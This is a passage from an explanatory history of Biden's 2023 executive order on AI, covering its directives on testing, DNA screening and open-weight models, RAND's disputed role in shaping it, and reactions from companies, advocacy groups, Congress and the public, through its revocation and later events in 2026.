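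NIST's 270-day deadline was July 26, 2024. Besides the guidance on red-teaming, it had to write companions to its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software, and begin work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department had the same deadline for planning and, as far as money allowed, building tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

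Developers could ignore NIST's guidelines, but one directive could lead to binding rules. The secretary of homeland security had to work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies then had to take steps to make at least parts of those guidelines mandatory. If officials had used all the time allowed, they would have reached that stage in late December 2024, about four weeks before the order was revoked.

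The order also addressed the concern that AI could help someone design a dangerous DNA sequence and order it from a commercial supplier. OSTP had 180 days to set up a framework encouraging suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen, unless they had no federally funded customers. The Defense Department also had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

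Biden's interest in faked voices and images led to fairly modest directives, none of which required companies to add watermarks. Commerce had to report on methods for labeling and detecting AI-made content and for preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse material, and then write guidance. OMB would use that guidance to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own official content.

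The order was also cautious about models whose weights anyone can download. Publishing weights helps researchers and smaller firms, but it lets users remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Biden asked Commerce to consult the public and report to him with recommendations within 270 days. He gave Sullivan and Reed the same deadline for a proposed national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which the rest of the order largely did not cover.

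### RAND's part in section 4

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the government, had played a key role in the order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the article in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing.

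RAND described its part more modestly. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson told Politico for the same article that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In a 2025 statement in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, RAND said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. RAND therefore accepts that it contributed, but it is unclear how much, and whether the White House used RAND's wording or only its advice.

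The amount matters because of who funded RAND's work on AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, traced the money to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing catastrophes. That spring it had given RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and Matheny had just joined a trust that helps oversee the company. RAND replied that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz said any profits from the investment would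 go to philanthropy.

Critics had two worries about this network. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought a licensing system would protect the leading companies, because few others could afford to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules aimed at the largest models would burden the richest companies and leave startups alone.

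RAND's leaders did want licensing. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that Matheny called for it in April 2023. That month Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had earlier worked in Biden's White House, circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND said this was because it was not yet final. Anthropic's position complicates the critics' account, since one of its co-founders, Jack Clark, publicly opposed licensing that June. Biden's order included no licensing requirement, so RAND's leaders did not get the policy the critics feared most.

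### Testing Cruz's claim

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official, Alstott (2023), made them in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, six weeks before the signing. The claim is easy to check against the text of the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
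|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports on clusters, at a higher threshold; planned identity checks and reports for foreign cloud customers only; set no security standard for clusters |
| Make developers of powerful models keep them secure from theft and leaks, perhaps starting at 10^26 operations | Used the same figure, but only required developers to report their security measures |
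| Have independent assessors review these models before and during training and before release, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results; created no independent review and no power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbor where companies and government can share safety problems | Section 4 created none |
| Make suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, check their customers | Encouraged customer checks and tied federal research money to them |
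| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening in the same way, with no length specified |

The order addressed the subjects of five of the six recommendations but adopted none in full, so "all six" is an overstatement. The most striking match is the 10^26 figure, but it is a round number that Alstott described as several times larger than any system yet made. Someone else looking for a threshold just beyond existing models could have chosen it independently.

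Even a perfect match would not prove that RAND was the source. The White House had announced the order in July, two months before Alstott testified. If RAND staff were already advising on it, the testimony could reflect the draft as easily as the draft reflected RAND's ideas. Other groups were also sending in proposals. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, submitted comments that July in *Response to OSTP National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023). It too had received Open Philanthropy grants, so a shared idea might reflect the influence of a common funder more than that of RAND. A poor match would not rule out RAND's involvement either, because officials could have weakened text that its staff wrote. RAND's admission that it helped is better evidence than the comparison.

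Cruz also called section 4 a plan to control speech. The closest provision in the text is the one on labeling, which required labels only on the government's own content.

### How Buchanan joined the White House

A later dispute concerned Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, who served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought Buchanan in from CSET, the Georgetown center Matheny had founded. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and other outside organizations. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month. Open Philanthropy committed $97 million to CSET between 2019 and 2021 and supplied nearly all its funding.

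Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed the law and the government's ethics requirements, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House officials. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The reimbursement partly supports him, since taxpayers ended up covering his salary. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its funders had dictated his views. Its main example of his influence was the restriction of advanced chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic also supported. It did not connect him to any provision of section 4.

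## How industry, civil society and Congress reacted

The day after Biden signed the order, the White House (2023) published a long page of reactions from companies, unions, advocacy groups and Democrats in Congress. All of them were favorable, in part because the staff who compiled the page quoted selectively. For example, they quoted the US Chamber of Commerce on the priorities it appreciated but left out the next sentence, which began "However". The groups' own statements are a better guide to what they thought, although some of the earliest responded to a fact sheet released the same morning, not to the order's text.

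### Large developers and their trade groups

The biggest developers responded politely and briefly. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the order "another critical step forward" and noted that it built on the voluntary commitments. Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, said the company was still reviewing the order but was confident that its existing practices would fit. In the more detailed *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), Anthropic welcomed NIST's new work on testing models and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, and suggested that NIST needed more money.

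These companies had little reason to object. Smith had told Congress that he supported licensing of AI by an independent government body, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), and Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also embraced licensing. The order required less of them than licensing would have. OpenAI declined to comment to Stars and Stripes, but its spokesperson pointed to a tweet in which Altman supported rules for established companies with powerful models and warned governments not to damage competition.

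Trade groups were more critical, even though they represented some of the same companies. NetChoice, whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, was the harshest. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* and warned that officials could now shut down AI investments on a whim. He also complained that Biden had added rules instead of examining how existing ones applied. Neither charge fits the text well, because the order gave officials no new power to shut down a model and many of its directives were for agencies to explain how existing law applied to AI. Axios noted that Amazon, Google and Meta also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order.

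The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's full statement, in *AI EO Timeline* (2023), was more balanced. The Chamber liked the measures on skilled workers and technical standards, but thought the short, overlapping deadlines would leave agencies too little time to hear from outsiders and lead to "ill-informed rulemaking". It also warned the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to respect the major questions doctrine, a Supreme Court rule that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

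The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) welcomed much of the order, including the call for a federal privacy law, but thought the duties on private companies were poorly matched to the risks. It also worried that Homeland Security would evaluate AI in schools, which count as critical infrastructure, without the Education Department. It believed that what it called a "directive" to the Federal Trade Commission on competition would weaken American leadership in technology, though Biden had only encouraged the commission to act. BSA (2023), another software trade group, called the order meaningful and said legislation was still necessary.

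The complaint about deadlines was probably the most practical of these, and people friendlier to the order shared it. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said in FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* that he could see the government "very much slipping on deadlines". Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani pointed out in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that agencies' compliance with a far easier requirement, a 2020 order to publish inventories of how they used AI, was still patchy three years later.

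### Investors, startups and open-source developers

Some investors suspected that the large developers accepted regulation because it would keep rivals out. Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of protest, whose signers included the chief executives of Replit, Mistral and Shopify. The law firm Fenwick's *Key Provisions and Impacts of Biden's Executive Order on AI Regulation* dates the letter to November 2 at the latest. It reports that the signers argued that the order's approach favored established companies, and that they wanted the government to support open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz called parts of the order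 "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", a term for an industry's leading companies bending the rules to their own advantage.

The reporting requirement was unlikely to protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, at least in 2023, because only a developer planning a training run larger than any publicly known, or the owner of a huge computing cluster, would have had to report anything. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, listed regulatory capture among its worries in *What's in the AI executive order* but conceded that the thresholds "don't come anywhere near directly impacting startups". Reporting would also have cost little compared with the computing. Someone from the image-generation company Midjourney said that "a single report is nothing" if you are spending $50 million on a training run.

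That comment appears in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a large collection of responses by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries that advanced AI could kill everyone. He complained that people were denouncing the order as premature regulation when it consisted almost entirely of requests for reports. But he took seriously one objection, that regulation tends to grow.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who helped found Google's AI lab, made that argument. He accepted that the order was not yet stifling startups or open source, but expected it to do so later, because computers get faster ("Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch") and governments usually add to reporting requirements over time. Epoch AI later projected that dozens of models would pass the threshold within a few years, which supports his point about faster computers. Officials could have raised the threshold, but Engine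 doubted they would do it quickly.

Ng and Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wanted the government to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. Fan gave the example of a robot dog fitted with a gun and a small image-recognition model, which would be deadly but use only a tiny fraction of the computing power set as the order's threshold. Mowshowitz replied that once anyone can download a capable general model, the government can't realistically police what people do with it, and that trying would require much more intrusive monitoring than watching a few large data centers. Fan's example shows that the threshold would miss some dangerous systems, but it is a weak argument against also requiring reports on the largest ones, and most of the order was about applications.

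Open-source developers disagreed about the order. Engine thought the reporting and security requirements would discourage companies from publishing their models. Narayanan and colleagues, who favor openness, thought the order was good news on balance. It contained no licensing or liability rules, which they considered the main threats to open models, and it did not require developers to keep model weights secret. Every open model at the time fell well below the reporting threshold. In July 2024 the Commerce Department finished the study of open models that Biden had requested and recommended monitoring them without restricting them for now, a better result for open source than the investors had feared.

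### Civil rights groups, privacy groups and unions

Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, was grateful that the White House had taken the civil rights community seriously. In The Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), Wiley called the order "a real step forward" but asked Congress for a law that would cover unintentional discrimination, protect privacy and let the public see whether AI is safe to use. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, welcomed the order's measures on discrimination and its requirement to disclose safety tests. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union approved of Biden's use of existing civil rights powers, according to the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*. The White House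 also listed the Center for Democracy and Technology among those praising the order, based on a tweet announcing that the order was coming. The tweet called the order a milestone but did not assess its text.

Rights groups were most disappointed by the order's approach to policing. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Common Dreams there was a "gaping hole" where limits on law enforcement should have been, and named predictive policing, pretrial risk assessments and facial recognition among the most harmful uses of AI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law praised the order's safeguards in housing, labor and health care but said it did not sufficiently address discriminatory facial recognition by police. The White House page quoted the committee's president but left out that criticism. The order did not limit facial recognition at the border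 either.

Both groups were right about the order itself, but OMB's draft guidance, released two days later, covered federal police. It did not cover the local forces that do most policing in the United States.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, writing in Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), objected to the exemptions for military, intelligence and other national security systems, which she called "huge loopholes". She accepted that secret programs might need different procedures, but saw no reason the order's principles should not apply to them. It was also unclear which systems the exemptions covered.

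Other critics listed rules that Biden had left out. Axios noted that the order did not require licenses for advanced models, ban the highest-risk uses, or make companies publish a model's size or training data. It was also unclear what the government could do if a company reported alarming test results. Narayanan and colleagues, who opposed licensing, still found a "glaring absence" of transparency requirements on everything from training data to how people used the models. Axios also said the order gave no guidance on copyright, though it did ask for recommendations once the Copyright Office had finished a study.

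The usual reply to complaints that the order was too weak was that a president can't do much more alone. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint and by then advised the Leadership Conference, said that Biden had acted "within the full range" of his authority. Robert Weissman, the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, was less satisfied but made a similar point, saying that White House measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". This is a good answer on licensing and a general privacy law, which would have needed Congress, but a weak one on federal police, border agencies and the military. Biden commanded those directly and could have given them firmer instructions on the day he signed.

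Union leaders welcomed the order but asked for more. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, applauded the order's attention to workers' rights, including collective bargaining, and said there was "much ground to cover" on accountability. Claude Cummings Jr., who led the Communications Workers of America, welcomed the planned principles for employers, which would be voluntary, and argued that a union contract is what gives workers a say in how their employer uses AI.

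Advocates of stronger competition policy also wanted more. In a letter to Lael Brainard that the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published in December, they welcomed the order but worried that the largest technology companies would use AI to entrench their dominance. SIIA, by contrast, had complained that Biden was doing too much about competition.

### Present harms and distant ones

Paul Barrett of New York University, also writing in Just Security, liked much of the order but thought that by covering nearly every imaginable risk, Biden had failed to set priorities. Barrett wanted immediate action on faked images, political misinformation and fraud, and argued that rules for today's AI would also be the best preparation for any later threat to humanity. Reed thought present and future harms both mattered. Harris said much the same in London that week, when she spoke of addressing the "full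 spectrum of AI risk".

Reed and Harris had the better case by number of directives, since most of the order dealt with existing or near-term uses of AI. As Narayanan and colleagues pointed out, the text never mentioned existential risk. But the strictest duties, which fell on private companies, concerned models that nobody had yet built, while people denied an apartment by biased software were promised only guidance.

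Those most worried about catastrophe were fairly pleased, and Mowshowitz described their mood as "cautious optimism". They most valued the government's adoption of computing power as a measure of which models to watch. Samuel Hammond, an economist, called a threshold "the light-touch approach". Mowshowitz hoped that the reports would lead to real safety requirements, which is roughly what Ng feared. Some wanted more at once. A reader replying to Mowshowitz in *On the Executive Order* called the threshold "unreasonably high", given that the rules only required companies to tell the government what they were doing.

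### Congress and the public

Democrats praised the order but said it was not enough. Schumer called AI "about the hardest thing I've attempted to undertake legislatively". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wanted Congress to fund the agencies that had to carry out the order. Jayapal and Markey welcomed its use of principles from the Blueprint (*Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order*, 2023).

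A few Democrats overstated what the order did. Senator Richard Blumenthal said it mirrored the framework he had written with Josh Hawley, a Republican, but that framework called for licensing and legal liability, and the order included neither. Cantwell (2023), in *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, credited the order with creating the safety institute that Harris announced separately two days later.

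Republican opposition developed more slowly. Soon after the signing, Romanoff told FedScoop that both parties in Congress had received the order well. In March 2024 a subcommittee of the Republican-controlled House held a hearing to review it. Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, testified that Biden was imposing new burdens on AI and on software generally without authorization from Congress. This was a broad version of the dispute over the Defense Production Act. Cruz attacked the order the same year over RAND's role in it. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had suggested in 2023 that it was better not to publicize Biden's work on AI safety, because Republicans would oppose it once it became prominent. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order.

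Republican voters seemed less hostile to the order. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,132 registered voters through online panels and reported that 69 percent supported the order and 15 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 64 percent supported it. The institute gave a margin of error of 3.8 points.

The 69 percent figure warrants caution, partly because the institute describes itself as advocating government policies against extreme risks from AI and so had a stake in the result. Few respondents can have read the order, so their answers must have depended heavily on the pollster's summary, and the institute's announcement paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them. In another question, respondents chose between restricting "potentially dangerous capabilities" and expanding access and lowering prices. Neither option included competition or innovation, which were what the order's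 critics were mostly worried about. A separate poll in Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* found that more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards for safety tests. That makes the general finding more believable, though such standards were probably among the easiest parts of the order to support.

### The predictions of 2023

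Barrett and Axios both warned in 2023 that a later president could reverse the order, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months after it was signed. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed a replacement that directed officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. Biden's order did not last long enough to properly test Ng's prediction that the reporting rules would spread to smaller companies.

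Some of the 2023 critics objected less to presidential power when they agreed with how it was used. NetChoice had accused Biden of using AI as an excuse to expand his power over the economy. In December 2025 it applauded Trump for an executive order that opposed state AI laws and assigned the Federal Communications Commission to develop transparency rules for AI. Wiley opposed that order, saying in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States* that there were still "no federal safeguards to speak of". Congress had not passed the legislation that nearly everyone had called for in 2023.

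On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. A few weeks later, the AI Policy Institute found that 68 percent of respondents, including 64 percent of Republicans, would support a formal government review before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Anthropic has also announced that the government issued it an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Szabo had warned in 2023 that officials might shut AI products down, but Biden's order gave them no power to do so.
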